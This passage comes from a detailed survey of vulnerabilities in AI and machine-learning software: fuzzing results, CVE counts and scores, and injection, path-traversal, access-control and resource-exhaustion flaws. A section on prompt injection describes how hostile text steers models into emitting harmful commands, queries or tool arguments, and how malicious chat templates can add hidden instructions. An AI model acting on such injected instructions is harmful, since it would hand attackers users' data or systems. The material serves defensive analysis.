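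Most of TensorFlow's reproduced crashes were deliberate aborts, which PyTorch does not use, so TensorFlow looks much worse than PyTorch in the second row of the table. Without the aborts, TensorFlow had 30 reproduced crashes in 412 kernels and PyTorch had 49 in 747, about 7% in each case. This comparison slightly favors PyTorch, because IvySyn reproduced a smaller share of PyTorch's crashes.

Deng and colleagues' tool, TensorScope, uses a different method that finds wrong answers as well as crashes. It runs equivalent functions from different frameworks on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It covered 1,658 functions in six frameworks: TensorFlow, TensorFlow Lite (a version for phones and small devices), PyTorch, ONNX Runtime, Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. In 72 hours it found 257 bugs, of which 177 were crashes and 80 inconsistent results. Missing checks caused 158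 of the bugs.

The inconsistencies can reduce a model's accuracy without causing a crash. MobileNet, an image classifier, was right 72.3% of the time in its original framework but only 68.8% of the time after a faulty converter translated it for another framework.

Few of the crashes that TensorScope found became CVE records. It found 100 crash bugs in MindSpore, 28 in PyTorch, 26 in TensorFlow and 23 in PaddlePaddle. The study lists eight CVE identifiers, of which five are for missing validation in TensorFlow and three are for code injection in PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. None covers a crash in MindSpore or PyTorch.

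In *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues examined 278 TensorFlow security records and 98 PyTorch bug reports, and turned the recurring causes into rules that a fuzzer called Orion uses to find new flaws. Common causes included pairs of tensors whose shapes did not match and tensors with unusual contents, such as very large, negative or missing values. Existing fuzzers mostly altered one argument at a time, so they were likely to miss flaws that depend on a mismatch between two arguments.

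Orion reported 135 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1. Developers had confirmed 76 of them when the study came out, including 69 previously unreported ones. Orion also found 14% more flaws in TensorFlow and 18% more in PyTorch than AtlasFuzz, a fuzzer that uses a language model to write test programs. Those comparisons used older versions of the libraries. AtlasFuzz is also an early tool of this kind, so the comparisons are a poor guide to what current models can find.

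### TensorFlow's rise and fall in the databases

Debian's security tracker listed the following CVE identifiers for TensorFlow on 8 January 2026. The other column comes from stack.watch's page of CVE records, *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*, as of 20 April 2026.

| Year | Debian, by year in the identifier | stack.watch, by year of publication |
|---|---|---|
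| 2019 | 2 | 7 |
| 2020 | 34 | 35 |
| 2021 | 201 | 201 |
| 2022 | 164 | 164 |
| 2023 | 22 | 22 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 (to 8 January) | 0 (to 20 April) |

Debian and stack.watch show the same overall pattern but don't match on every record. Each lists 22 flaws for 2023, 21 of which appear in both. Debian also includes a flaw that has a 2023 identifier but became public in July 2024, while stack.watch includes one in Java code that unpacks TensorFlow models.

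Counting OSV entries by the year in their names would falsely suggest a surge of TensorFlow flaws in 2026. The Python database published new entries for old TensorFlow flaws in July 2026, often several for one flaw. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 3243* (2026) is one of three entries with 2026 numbers for CVE-2022-35960, and OSV's *PYSEC 2026 971* (2026) is one of three for CVE-2022-41880. Some flaws probably have several entries because TensorFlow has been distributed under several package names. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 752*, for example, covers only `tensorflow-gpu`.

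Several groups were searching TensorFlow intensively in the years when its vulnerability counts were high. TensorFlow's advisories for 2020 credit a team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 with a series of flaws, and the same team reported others in 2022. TensorFlow's own developers found some of the 2021 flaws. IvySyn's 39 identifiers equal nearly a quarter of the 2022 total, though some of them may be numbered under other years.

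TensorFlow also raised the count by listing similar flaws separately. Its advisory list for 2021 has separate entries for crashes in individual operations, even when the mistakes look alike. This is consistent with the CVE rule that flaws count separately if developers can fix them separately. A library with hundreds of operations can therefore receive dozens of identifiers for the same kind of mistake.

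The project appears to have requested its CVE identifiers in bulk. Of the 201 that begin with CVE-2021, 200 fall into three unbroken sequences of 108, 58 and 34. Some entries may also be duplicates, since CVE-2022-41902 and CVE-2022-41910 have the same description and cite the same code change as the fix.

PyTorch had four CVE records when Shiri Harzevili and colleagues prepared the Orion study, while TensorFlow had 407 advisories. IvySyn and TensorScope found comparable numbers of memory faults in the two libraries, so most of the difference must come from how the projects handled reports.

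The fall in TensorFlow records after 2022 is harder to explain. Some of it probably reflects better code, since TensorFlow's developers had added hundreds of checks, each of which permanently removed a fault. But a lack of remaining flaws is unlikely to be the explanation, because Orion found new ones in version 2.13.0, after TensorFlow had fixed the last large batch of numbered flaws in version 2.12.0. The study's total of 76 confirmed flaws includes PyTorch's, so it does not give the exact number for TensorFlow. Even so, stack.watch lists only four TensorFlow records published after March 2023.

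A change in TensorFlow's security policy may explain part of the fall. The introduction to an older version mentions guidelines for reporting vulnerabilities, while the introduction to the version in use by June 2026 also mentions guidelines on what counts as a vulnerability. Researchers may also have lost interest, either because TensorFlow had become less popular or because another crash in an obscure operation was no longer publishable. The yearly totals don't show how much each of these factors contributed, if at all.

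### The records of 2025 and 2026

TensorFlow has two records from 2025, and neither describes an out-of-bounds access in a numerical kernel. CVE-2025-0649 affects TensorFlow Serving, the project's inference server, which could crash because a function that handled JSON called itself without limit. According to CVE-2025-55556, TensorFlow 2.18.0 gave random results after compiling an embedding layer, which turns words or other items into lists of numbers. Comparing compiled and uncompiled results, much as TensorScope compares frameworks, would reveal a fault like this. stack.watch wrongly labels this second record "Embedded Malicious Code", perhaps through confusion over the word "embedding".

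By 2026, AI-assisted searches were producing large numbers of reports for other open-source projects, but as of 20 April they had not led to another surge in TensorFlow identifiers. The more serious memory errors from this period were in code that handles data from outsiders, such as PyTorch's restricted loader, vLLM's handling of tensors in prompts, and llama.cpp. An attacker can reach this code much more easily than an obscure numerical operation.

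### Crashes and control of memory

A crash proves only that an attacker can stop the program. To run their own code, the attacker usually needs control over what the program writes and where, as well as a way around the operating system's defences.

Christou and colleagues investigated how many of IvySyn's crashes might give an attacker that kind of control. They used AddressSanitizer, a tool that identifies the cause of an invalid memory access, on 55 of the 59 crashes of this type. The other four occurred in GPU code, which the tool could not analyse.

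| Cause | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 18 | 10 |
| Other invalid read | 6 | 16 |
| Other invalid write | 2 | 3 |

The 28 null pointer errors could only crash the program. The other 27 were more dangerous because an attacker might be able to choose the address and so read or change other data. Only five of these were writes. Those five suggest that code execution may be possible, but the study did not build working attacks to demonstrate it.

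Of IvySyn's 39 CVE identifiers, 22 were for deliberate aborts, which cannot corrupt memory. TensorFlow's 2023 records also consist mainly of crashes. Stack.watch lists 22 records for that year, and 17 of them have a severity score of 7.5, which usually means a remote attack that harms only availability. These scores assume that an attacker can supply the arguments remotely, which is false for many programs that use TensorFlow.

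Some advisories mention code execution without explaining how an attacker would achieve it. According to the description of CVE-2022-41900, access to memory outside the user's control can lead to "a crash or remote code execution". GitLab labels the flaw an out-of-bounds write, while stack.watch labels it an out-of-bounds read, which by itself would not let an attacker change anything. Arch Linux lists CVE-2021-41219, which involves a null reference, under "arbitrary code execution", although Christou and colleagues found that null pointer errors led only to crashes.

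The warning about CVE-2022-41894, in TensorFlow Lite, is better supported. One kernel used the number of input channels where it should have used the number of output channels, so it could write past the end of its output buffer. According to the advisory, an attacker could craft a model to choose the values it wrote there. This would bring the attacker much closer to controlling the program than an unexplained crash would, but the flaw affected only applications that used TensorFlow Lite's slower reference kernels. TensorFlow 2.11 fixed it.

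### Model-file parsers and inference engines

llama.cpp and ggml, the numerical library beneath it, are written largely in C and C++, so memory errors can occur while they load a model as well as while they run it. Their model files use a format called GGUF, which avoids pickle but still contains counts, lengths and positions. The parser uses these numbers to decide how much memory to reserve and where to find each tensor, so it has to treat every one as a possible lie. It must also check that the operating system actually provided the memory it asked for.

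CVE-2024-41130 is a null pointer error in the ggml function that opens GGUF files, and it affects llama.cpp builds before b3427. Such an error would normally just crash the program, which is a nuisance on a personal laptop but more serious for a service that loads its customers' files.

CVE-2026-137567, the out-of-bounds write in llama.cpp with a severity score of 9.3, is potentially much worse. The score includes harm to more than availability, so whoever assigned it thought an attacker might do more than stop the server. It reflects a judgement about the worst likely outcome and doesn't show that anyone has run code through the flaw. An operator still has good reason to assume the worst, because upgrading to build b12658 or later is the remedy either way.

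## Injection through expressions, templates and model output

In an injection flaw, a program passes unchecked input text to software that executes it, such as the Python interpreter, a template engine, a database or a command shell. Most of TensorFlow's memory errors also began with unchecked input, but that input was a number.

Python makes it easy to run untrusted text as code by mistake. Its built-in function `eval` evaluates a string as a Python expression and returns the result, and `exec` runs a string as a program. A developer who wants a calculator can pass "2 + 3" to `eval` and get 5. But `eval` accepts any Python expression, including one that deletes files, so the calculator is safe only while the developer controls the string. In machine-learning software, the string may come from a user, a downloaded model's settings, a language model's answer or a network request.

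### Expressions that a library evaluates

PyTorch can compile a Python function into a form that runs without Python. The compiler needs the types of the function's inputs and outputs, which a programmer can state in a line of text called a type annotation. PyTorch passed this line to `eval`, so a malicious annotation could run arbitrary code. OSV's *PyTorch vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2022) lists every version before 1.13.1 as affected by this flaw, CVE-2022-45907.

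GitHub gave CVE-2022-45907 a score of 9.8, on the assumption that an attacker can supply the annotation over a network without logging in. Usually the person who writes the annotation also writes the program and can already run code. The score suits a service that compiles strangers' code and is too high for almost everyone else. CISA, whose assessment is reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2022-45907* (2022), lists no known exploitation and judges that attackers could not easily automate an attack.

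The type of flaw also differs between the records. GitHub labels it CWE-77 (command injection), while the CVE record has CWE-94 (code injection). CWE-94 fits better because the text becomes Python code, not a system command.

MindsDB, which lets people use AI models through database queries, had a similar flaw that was easier to reach. Wang and colleagues trace CVE-2024-45846 to an unprotected `eval` in MindsDB's connection to the vector database Weaviate. The evaluated text came from a user's query, which an outsider is much more likely to supply than a type annotation.

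### Templates supplied with a model or a prompt

A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in. Many Python programs use the template engine Jinja, whose templates can also contain conditions, loops and expressions. A Jinja template is therefore a small program, and unless restricted, it can access the rest of Python.

Each family of language models expects conversations in its own layout, with particular markers between messages, so developers often supply a chat template in `tokenizer_config.json`, a configuration file that people download with the model's weights. Reading this JSON file cannot run code, but the template becomes dangerous when a program passes it to Jinja. Someone who avoids pickle by choosing weights in the safetensors format can still receive a harmful template.

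LiteLLM, the interface to many language models, rendered these templates without restriction. A malicious configuration file could run code on the server, according to OSV's *LiteLLM has Server-Side Template Injection vulnerability in /completions endpoint* (2026). Version 1.34.42 fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-2952. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-2952*, the developers replaced Jinja's ordinary environment with a sandboxed one, which blocks operations that a template could use to reach the rest of the program.

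The same fault affected spacy-llm, which connects language models to spaCy, a library for analysing text. GCVE's *Spacy-LLM Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the advisory, GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h, which covers versions up to 0.7.2. Its description mentions only a crafted "template field". The developers' release notes, in Explosion's *Releases*, add that the attack requires someone to load an untrusted configuration file. Version 0.7.3 uses Jinja's sandbox.

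Explosion released that version on 13 January 2025, and the advisory appeared on 5 March, 51 days later. GitHub reviewed it within an hour. Until then, anyone who read the release notes could learn of the flaw, but Dependabot could not send an alert.

GitHub rates the spacy-llm flaw as high severity, although the CVSS 3.1 vector in the same advisory gives a score of 9.8, which is critical. The advisory's version 4 vector records public demonstration code but no attacks using it. This lowers the version 4 score and probably explains the rating.

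Shifat and colleagues use the spacy-llm advisory to illustrate risks that pass through a language model. It is a poor example because Jinja fills in the template to produce the prompt, so the harmful code can run before the model receives anything. Wang and colleagues found seven CVE records for this kind of template injection. They group them with unsafe model files as flaws in how software handles downloaded resources, which is more sensible.

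### Model output that a program runs as code

Language models used to be unreliable at arithmetic but fairly good at writing short programs. LangChain's `LLMMathChain` therefore asked a model to turn a mathematical question into Python and ran that code with `exec`. A user could ask for something other than mathematics, and LangChain would run whatever code the model wrote.

OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection* (2023) covers this flaw, CVE-2023-29374, and scores it 9.8. It lists 0.0.131 as the last affected version but gives no fixed version. Under the OSV rules, a scanner treats 0.0.132 and all later versions as safe.

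Other parts of LangChain had the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023), published that August, describes code execution through two more functions in versions up to 0.0.194, one of which also handles mathematical questions. A developer who upgraded from 0.0.131 to 0.0.150 in the spring would have cleared the first alert but still had the second flaw, which had not yet been recorded.

LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to documents and other data, used the same approach for tables. Its `PandasQueryEngine` had a model write Python code to answer a question about a table, then ran the code with `exec`. Wang and colleagues point out that this exposes the server if a developer offers the feature through a website or a chatbot in a workplace messaging system. On a researcher's own laptop, a malicious question harms only the person who types it, but an attack can still come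 from text that someone else has put in the table or another source.

The databases list different fixed versions for this LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2023-39662. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-148* (2023), from the Python database, gives 0.7.14. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023), gives 0.9.14, dozens of releases later. GitHub's number is probably right, because its entry links to two code changes and was updated in September 2024, ten months after the Python entry last changed. The Python entry's number is the next release after the range in the description, "v.0.7.13 and before", and 0.7.13 may only have been the newest version when someone reported the flaw. A scanner that used only the Python database could have missed a vulnerable installation.

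### Model output that a program runs as a query

A program can also send a model's output to a database. LangChain's `GraphCypherQAChain` answers questions about a graph database, which stores items and the links between them. A model turns each question into a query in the query language Cypher, and LangChain runs it. In CVE-2024-8309, an attacker could word a question so that the model wrote a harmful query.

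huntr, which assigned the identifier, lists versions before 0.3.0 as affected in CVE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024). According to its description, an attacker could read private data, cross the boundaries between customers who share a database, or delete everything. The label is CWE-89 (SQL injection), although Cypher is a different language from SQL.

Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* makes the same scoring choices as huntr, while the NVD chose very differently:

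| Choice | huntr and Red Hat | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Network |
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | Low for each | High for each |
| Score | 4.9 | 9.8 |

Red Hat rates the impact low because an attacker needs an endpoint that accepts user input, and because LangChain already advised developers in its documentation to control access to the database. The first reason is weak, because question-answering systems are built to take questions from users. Changing only the attack vector to "network" would raise the score to 5.6. The low rating for harm is also hard to reconcile with huntr's warning that an attacker could delete all the data.

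The point about access control is better, because an attacker can't change or delete anything if the program connects to the database through a read-only account. The score falls from 9.8 to 7.5 if only the harm to confidentiality is counted and the NVD's other choices are kept. LangChain's developers could not restrict database accounts for their users, because each operator sets up their own.

### Where prompt injection enters

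Prompt injection uses text to make a language model depart from its developer's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly or hide it in a web page or document that the model later reads. The model then outputs something harmful, such as a command to delete files, but the command has no effect until a program executes it.

Wang and colleagues found 24 CVE records in which a program used a model's output without adequate checks. Eleven of these flaws let attackers run code or commands, five let them inject database queries and four let them manipulate files. Three let them put a script into a web page, as in CVE-2024-1602 in LoLLMs-WebUI, a browser interface for language models. The last let them make a server send requests on their behalf. The study also includes 91 injection flaws that it classes as traditional. At least in this collection, which is drawn largely from huntr, most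 injection flaws therefore don't depend on a model's output.

Advisories normally name the library code that executes the output, because changing the model doesn't remove the flaw. LangChain users can switch models without changing `LLMMathChain`. A newer model might refuse more malicious requests, but `LLMMathChain` would still call `exec` on the output from any that succeed.

A record may not mention the model at all. The description of the LangChain mathematics flaw refers to prompt injection, while that of the LlamaIndex flaw mentions only the `exec` parameter and the function. GitHub labels both CWE-94 and its more general parent, CWE-74. Someone searching for "prompt injection" would find the first and miss the second, although both programs ran code that a model had written. CWE-1426, the newer type for unchecked model output, would describe both flaws, but neither advisory uses it.

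An attacker can also influence a program less directly. In LangChain's deserialisation flaw CVE-2025-68664, the model's response contained harmful data instead of harmful code.

### Servers that connect models to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server offers functions such as searching files or managing a cloud service. The model chooses a function and supplies its arguments, and the server carries out the request.

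Shifat and colleagues describe two MCP advisories, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf and GHSA-6f6r-m9pv-67jw, in which an attacker's text reaches a command through the arguments that the model sends to a tool. An outsider can partly control these arguments, although the developer may have thought of them as coming from the model and therefore as part of the application.

An ordinary web application can make the same mistake with text from a form. In both cases, the developer can pass each argument to the command separately instead of joining them into one string for a shell to interpret. This prevents an argument from adding a second command, but a model can still produce a harmful argument that is valid, such as the name of a file the user wanted to keep.

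Shifat and colleagues' sample included 18 advisories that involved prompt injection. Five were labelled CWE-77 (command injection) and four CWE-79 (cross-site scripting). The sample ends in January 2026 and is too small to show how common either problem is among MCP servers.

### Code that a server accepts directly

Langflow users can write their own application components in Python, and Langflow's server had a function for checking this code. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could run code through this function without logging in or involving a model.

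Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found this flaw, CVE-2025-3248. VulnCheck, which assigned the identifier, labelled it CWE-306 (missing authentication for a critical function), and NIST's analysts added CWE-94 (code injection). A count using only VulnCheck's label would leave one of the best-documented code injection flaws in AI software out of the injection category.

GCVE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025) collects the evidence of exploitation:

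| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record |
| 5 May 2025 | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue |
| 6 May 2025 | First attempt in the Shadowserver Foundation's data |
| 26 May 2025 | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with it |
| 22 July 2026 | Shadowserver counts 32 connections in one day |

Shadowserver, a non-profit that monitors internet attacks, runs decoy systems (honeypots) that record what attackers try. Its figures show that people were still looking for vulnerable Langflow servers more than a year after the fix, but not how many real servers they took over. CISA's KEV entry is stronger evidence of real attacks. A copy of the entry from February 2026 listed ransomware use as "Unknown", but by July CISA listed the flaw as used in ransomware campaigns.

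A similar flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public in March 2026. Langflow lets the owner of an application, called a flow, make it public so that visitors can run it without an account. In versions before 1.9.0, a visitor could send a replacement for the stored flow, including new Python code, and the server ran that code with `exec`, without a sandbox. CVE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 under CVSS version 4.

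CISA added this flaw to the KEV catalogue on 25 March, five days after the record appeared, compared with 28 days for the earlier flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives 8 April as the deadline for federal agencies, so they had two weeks instead of three. The first attacks may have come before CISA acted. An operator who updated once a month could easily have installed the fix too late.

The record is also slightly unclear about which version contains the fix. GitHub, which assigned the identifier, gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but CISA added a link to version 1.8.2 that is marked as a patch. Version 1.9.0 or later is the safer choice because it is outside the range GitHub lists as affected.

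### What a patch can and cannot repair

Langflow's developers fixed the 2025 flaw by requiring a login. This blocks people without an account, but not a malicious user or someone with a stolen password. They could not use the same fix for the 2026 flaw because public flows are supposed to work without a login, so the server had to stop accepting code from visitors.

When a feature needs only a small part of what `eval` or `exec` can do, the most reliable fix is to replace the call with a restricted parser. For example, a parser for type annotations can accept only types, and one for a calculator can accept only numbers and operators. This doesn't work for features meant to run arbitrary Python, such as Langflow's custom components or an agent that writes and tests code.

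For those features, developers can use a sandbox, which runs the code but limits what it can access. Sandboxes have flaws too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) covers CVE-2025-27516, which let an untrusted template escape Jinja's sandbox until Jinja's developers fixed it. A project that had adopted the sandbox to fix its own template flaw therefore also had to update Jinja.

Developers can also misunderstand what a sandbox blocks. A comment in LangChain's code stated that Jinja's sandbox blocked all access to objects' attributes and methods. LangChain's *fix(core): correct misleading jinja2 sandboxing comment* explains that the sandbox blocks only certain internal attributes and allows ordinary ones. The comment was left over from a stricter version that the project later withdrew. A developer who relied on it might have passed a template an object with a dangerous method.

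Whoever writes a chat template controls the text it produces, even if the template runs in a perfect sandbox. A malicious template could add hidden instructions to every prompt without running any forbidden code. This is another reason people who download a model have to trust its template.

Narrower permissions limit the damage when harmful output gets through. In its current documentation for *GraphCypherQAChain*, its graph database feature, LangChain tells developers to give the database account only the permissions it needs. Developers must also explicitly acknowledge that the feature can make dangerous requests, which may discourage careless use but does not make the queries safer. The CVE record treats versions from 0.3.0 onwards as unaffected, but LangChain still runs queries written by a model, so an operator who has cleared the alert still has to restrict the account.

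LangChain's *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* says that narrow permissions will "mitigate though not eliminate" the risk. Suppose a shop's chatbot uses one read-only account that can see every customer's orders. If a customer gets the model to look up someone else's order, the database will allow it because the account already has permission. To prevent this, the shop has to restrict each session to the logged-in customer's orders and enforce that restriction outside the model.

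No library update can ensure that a model ignores malicious instructions. If an agent has permission to send email, an attacker may cause it to send a private document to the wrong person even though the library works as intended. People disagree about whether such a case deserves a CVE identifier. The operator can remove the permission or require a person to approve each message, but both make the agent less useful.

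Many users were also waiting for fixes that developers could have made. When Shifat and colleagues collected their data, 30 of the 162 advisories for Python packages and 18 of the 96 for JavaScript packages on npm had no fix. These figures cover all types of flaw, and some of the newer advisories may since have received a fix.

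## Path traversal, missing access control and resource exhaustion in servers

In Langflow's two exploited flaws, the software allowed code injection and failed to check who was sending the code. Many other advisories for machine-learning servers involve no injection. They describe faults that web developers have dealt with for decades: a server returns the wrong file, lets an ordinary user act as an administrator, or runs out of memory.

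One reason is that much of this software began as a tool for a single person. MLflow can run on a researcher's laptop, and LiteLLM was a Python library before it became a gateway for whole companies. A program needs few checks on requests from the computer's owner, who can already open any file and change any setting. The same code becomes vulnerable once colleagues or strangers can send it requests over a network. Developers then have to restrict every function that a request can reach, and they can easily miss one. A few projects left the restrictions out on purpose. For example, Ray, which spreads Python programs across many machines, was designed without a login.

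### File names that lead outside a directory

A server that stores files usually keeps them in one directory and lets users ask for them by name. It joins the directory and the name to form a path. In a path, two dots stand for the directory above, so a server that keeps its files in `/data/models` might behave like this:

| Requested name | File that the server opens |
|---|---|
| `bird.bin` | `/data/models/bird.bin` |
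| `../notes.txt` | `/data/notes.txt` |

In path traversal (CWE-22), a request reaches a file outside the permitted directory. The reliable defence is to work out the final path and then check that it is inside the directory. Rejecting names with two dots is weaker, because an absolute path, which starts from the top of the file system, doesn't need them. Web addresses make the problem harder because they have several parts and more than one way to write the same character. The code that checks an address may therefore interpret it differently from the code that opens the file.

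MLflow has had repeated path traversal flaws. It lets users specify the address where it stores models and other results. In CVE-2023-6909, fixed in version 2.9.2, an attacker could use such an address to reach other files on the server. OSV's *CVE-2024-1594* (2024) describes a similar flaw that used a different part of the address. CVE-2024-3848 followed a month later, and NVD's *CVE-2024-3848 Detail* identifies it as a bypass of the 2023 fix. The check skipped one part of the address, so an attacker could hide a path there.

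The description of CVE-2024-3848 mentions only version 2.11.0, probably the one the finder tested. GCVE's *GHSA-rfqq-wq6w-72jm* (2024) gives a wider range, from 2.9.2, the release that was supposed to have fixed the problem, up to but not including 2.12.1.

More path traversal records followed in 2026:

| Record | Source of the unchecked path | Possible harm | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
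| CVE-2026-2033 | Path of a stored file | Running code | 3.8.0rc0 |
| PYSEC-2026-425 | File names inside an archive | Overwriting files, gaining privileges | 3.9.0rc0 |
| CVE-2026-2614 | Stated location of a prompt | Reading files | 3.10.0 |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), MLflow checked the location of a newly registered model but skipped the check if the request was marked as a prompt. It stored the unchecked location, and another function later served files from there. According to the AI-written summary in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), version 3.10.0 rejects absolute paths and local file addresses for prompts too.

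Only CVE-2024-3848 clearly resulted from a failed fix. The flaws of 2026 were in other parts of MLflow, where the developers had to apply the same rule again. Developers would be less likely to forget the check if every path went through one shared function, although CVE-2026-2614 shows that a single exception to such a check can defeat it.

OSV's record for the archive flaw, *PYSEC-2026-425*, is inconsistent about which versions are affected. Its description covers versions before 3.7.0, but its range continues to 3.9.0rc0. A scanner would therefore flag version 3.8.0, which someone reading the description would consider safe. Upgrading to 3.9.0 or later avoids both ranges.

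Path traversal is worse when the attacker can write files as well as read them, because replacing the right file can make the server run the attacker's code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) describes code execution without a login. The code runs with the rights of the account that MLflow uses, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2658* notes, so the damage depends partly on what the operator lets that account do. Limiting it to MLflow's own files protects the rest of the machine, but not the models and results. By default, MLflow's server also accepts connections only from its own machine, whereas the severity scores are for servers that other machines can reach. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-422* (2026) gives an older path traversal flaw, fixed in version 2.9.2, a score of 9.8, which would be far too high for a private installation on a laptop.

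### Who may do what

Even when a request names a file in the right directory, the server must check that the user has permission to access it. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-2651*, MLflow did not check permissions for individual files when handling large uploads, so one user could overwrite another's model, and malicious code in the replacement could run when someone loaded it. The flaw exists only when the server is set to handle stored files itself, which has been the default since MLflow 2.0. Averlon gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0, a later test build, as affected. Because these statements conflict, a later release is the safer choice.

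Authentication establishes who is sending a request, and authorisation decides what that person may do. LiteLLM needs both because a company can give its staff individual LiteLLM keys while the gateway holds the keys to the company's accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three relevant roles: regular users, who can call models and manage their own keys; administrators of one organisation; and administrators of the whole gateway.

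In CVE-2026-35029, the function that changes the LiteLLM gateway's configuration did not check the caller's role. Any user with a valid key could use it to read files on the server, take over an administrator's account or run code. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Update* that version 1.83.0 restricts the function to gateway administrators. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), the flaw scores 8.7 under CVSS version 4, and no change of settings protects older versions. Operators who could not upgrade could only limit who had keys.

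News sites covered this flaw in October 2026, when it was already six months old:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April | GitHub reviews the advisory |
| 6 April | The NVD lists the CVE record |
| 7 April | First probing of the vulnerable function |
| 5–12 May | Attempts to read files from servers |
| 13 July | The Python database publishes its entry |
| 13 October | The security company Check Point publishes its account |

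The first two dates come from GCVE's *GHSA-53mr-6c8q-9789* (2026). Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports the probing and the attempts to read files. Anyone who first learned of the flaw from the October coverage had been at risk of attack since the spring.

Check Point's account also covered CVE-2026-59823, a case of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address of the attacker's choice. This is particularly damaging in a gateway such as LiteLLM, which attaches a provider's key to the requests it sends, because a redirected request can take the key with it. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) gives 1.83.9 as the version that fixes both flaws, while LiteLLM and OSV give 1.83.0 for the first. An operator who upgraded to 1.83.0 in April was therefore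 probably still exposed to CVE-2026-59823.

LiteLLM has had the redirection problem more than once. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) covers a much older version, 1.38.10, in which users could choose the destination of a request. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes another flaw of this type, which appeared in September 2026 and was caused by gaps in the existing checks. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 are among the versions that fix it. As with MLflow's paths, the feature has a legitimate use, so the developers cannot just remove it. Some companies need it to send requests to their own model servers.

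Request forgery also weakens the common precaution of keeping a service on a private address. LMDeploy, the InternLM project's toolkit for running language models, had such a flaw (CVE-2026-33626) in a feature that fetches images. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded an attacker using it to send three probes in 36 seconds, looking for a database and other services on the same machine. Those services might have refused a connection from outside but accepted one from LMDeploy. Version 0.12.3 checks the addresses it is asked to fetch from and blocks all three probes.

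### The attacker's starting point

The LiteLLM flaws of 2026 differ greatly in what an attacker needs at the start.

| Identifier | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | A server with an optional login method switched on | Another user's session | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any valid key | Control of the configuration | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Providers' keys | 1.83.9 |
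| CVE-2026-59819 | High privileges | Limited reading of files | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access | Use of connected tools | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-145672 | Network access | Reading of files | 1.103.10 and three others |

CVE-2026-35030 arose because LiteLLM cached recent logins under only the first 20 characters of each login token. Different tokens can begin with the same characters, so a forged token could match another user's. The fix uses a hash of the whole token. Veria Labs found the flaw during an audit that LiteLLM commissioned after attackers published a malicious release of the library in March.

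According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), LiteLLM rejected an invalid key but then fell back on a second login method. This fallback replaced the failed result with an empty user record and let the request continue.

Two flaws in the table involve reading files, and their scores are almost at opposite ends of the scale. OSV's *CVE-2026-59819* (2026) scores 2.1, because the attacker needs high privileges and gains little. CVE-2026-145672, published on 6 December 2026, scores 10.0 in OffSeq's copy of the record. Reading a file without a login harms only confidentiality, which led to a score of 7.5 for MLflow's CVE-2024-1594. VulnCheck, which gave the LiteLLM flaw its 10.0, also counted harm to integrity, availability and other systems. It probably assumed that an attacker would find keys or passwords in the files and use them in further attacks. That is a reasonable assumption about a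 gateway, but no second organisation had scored the flaw on the day it appeared.

Keys are not always hard to get, although the scores for flaws that need one assume that they are. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default administrator key or required no login. On such a server, a stranger already has the privileges that an attacker would otherwise have to exploit CVE-2026-35029 to get, and upgrading does not help until the operator changes the key. Wiz scanned only gateways reachable from the internet, so the share among all installations is probably lower.

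LiteLLM's bug bounty may also affect which of these flaws researchers look for. When Dholakia and Jaffer announced the program, it paid only for supply-chain compromises and access without a login. A researcher who found another flaw like CVE-2026-35029, which requires a key to exploit, would have earned nothing.

Palmer quotes Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, who calls the two flaws Check Point describes "familiar application security failures". The description fits nearly everything in the table. But a gateway is an unusually valuable target, because it can hold a company's keys to every AI provider the company uses.

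### Small requests that use a lot of memory

An attacker causes resource exhaustion by requesting more work than the server can do, which the server then starts processing. The attacker doesn't need access to a forbidden file or a stolen key.

Language models are especially prone to this because they need far more memory than the text itself. While a model processes a request, the server keeps intermediate results for every token, usually in GPU memory. For a typical design, the amount is:

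memory per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

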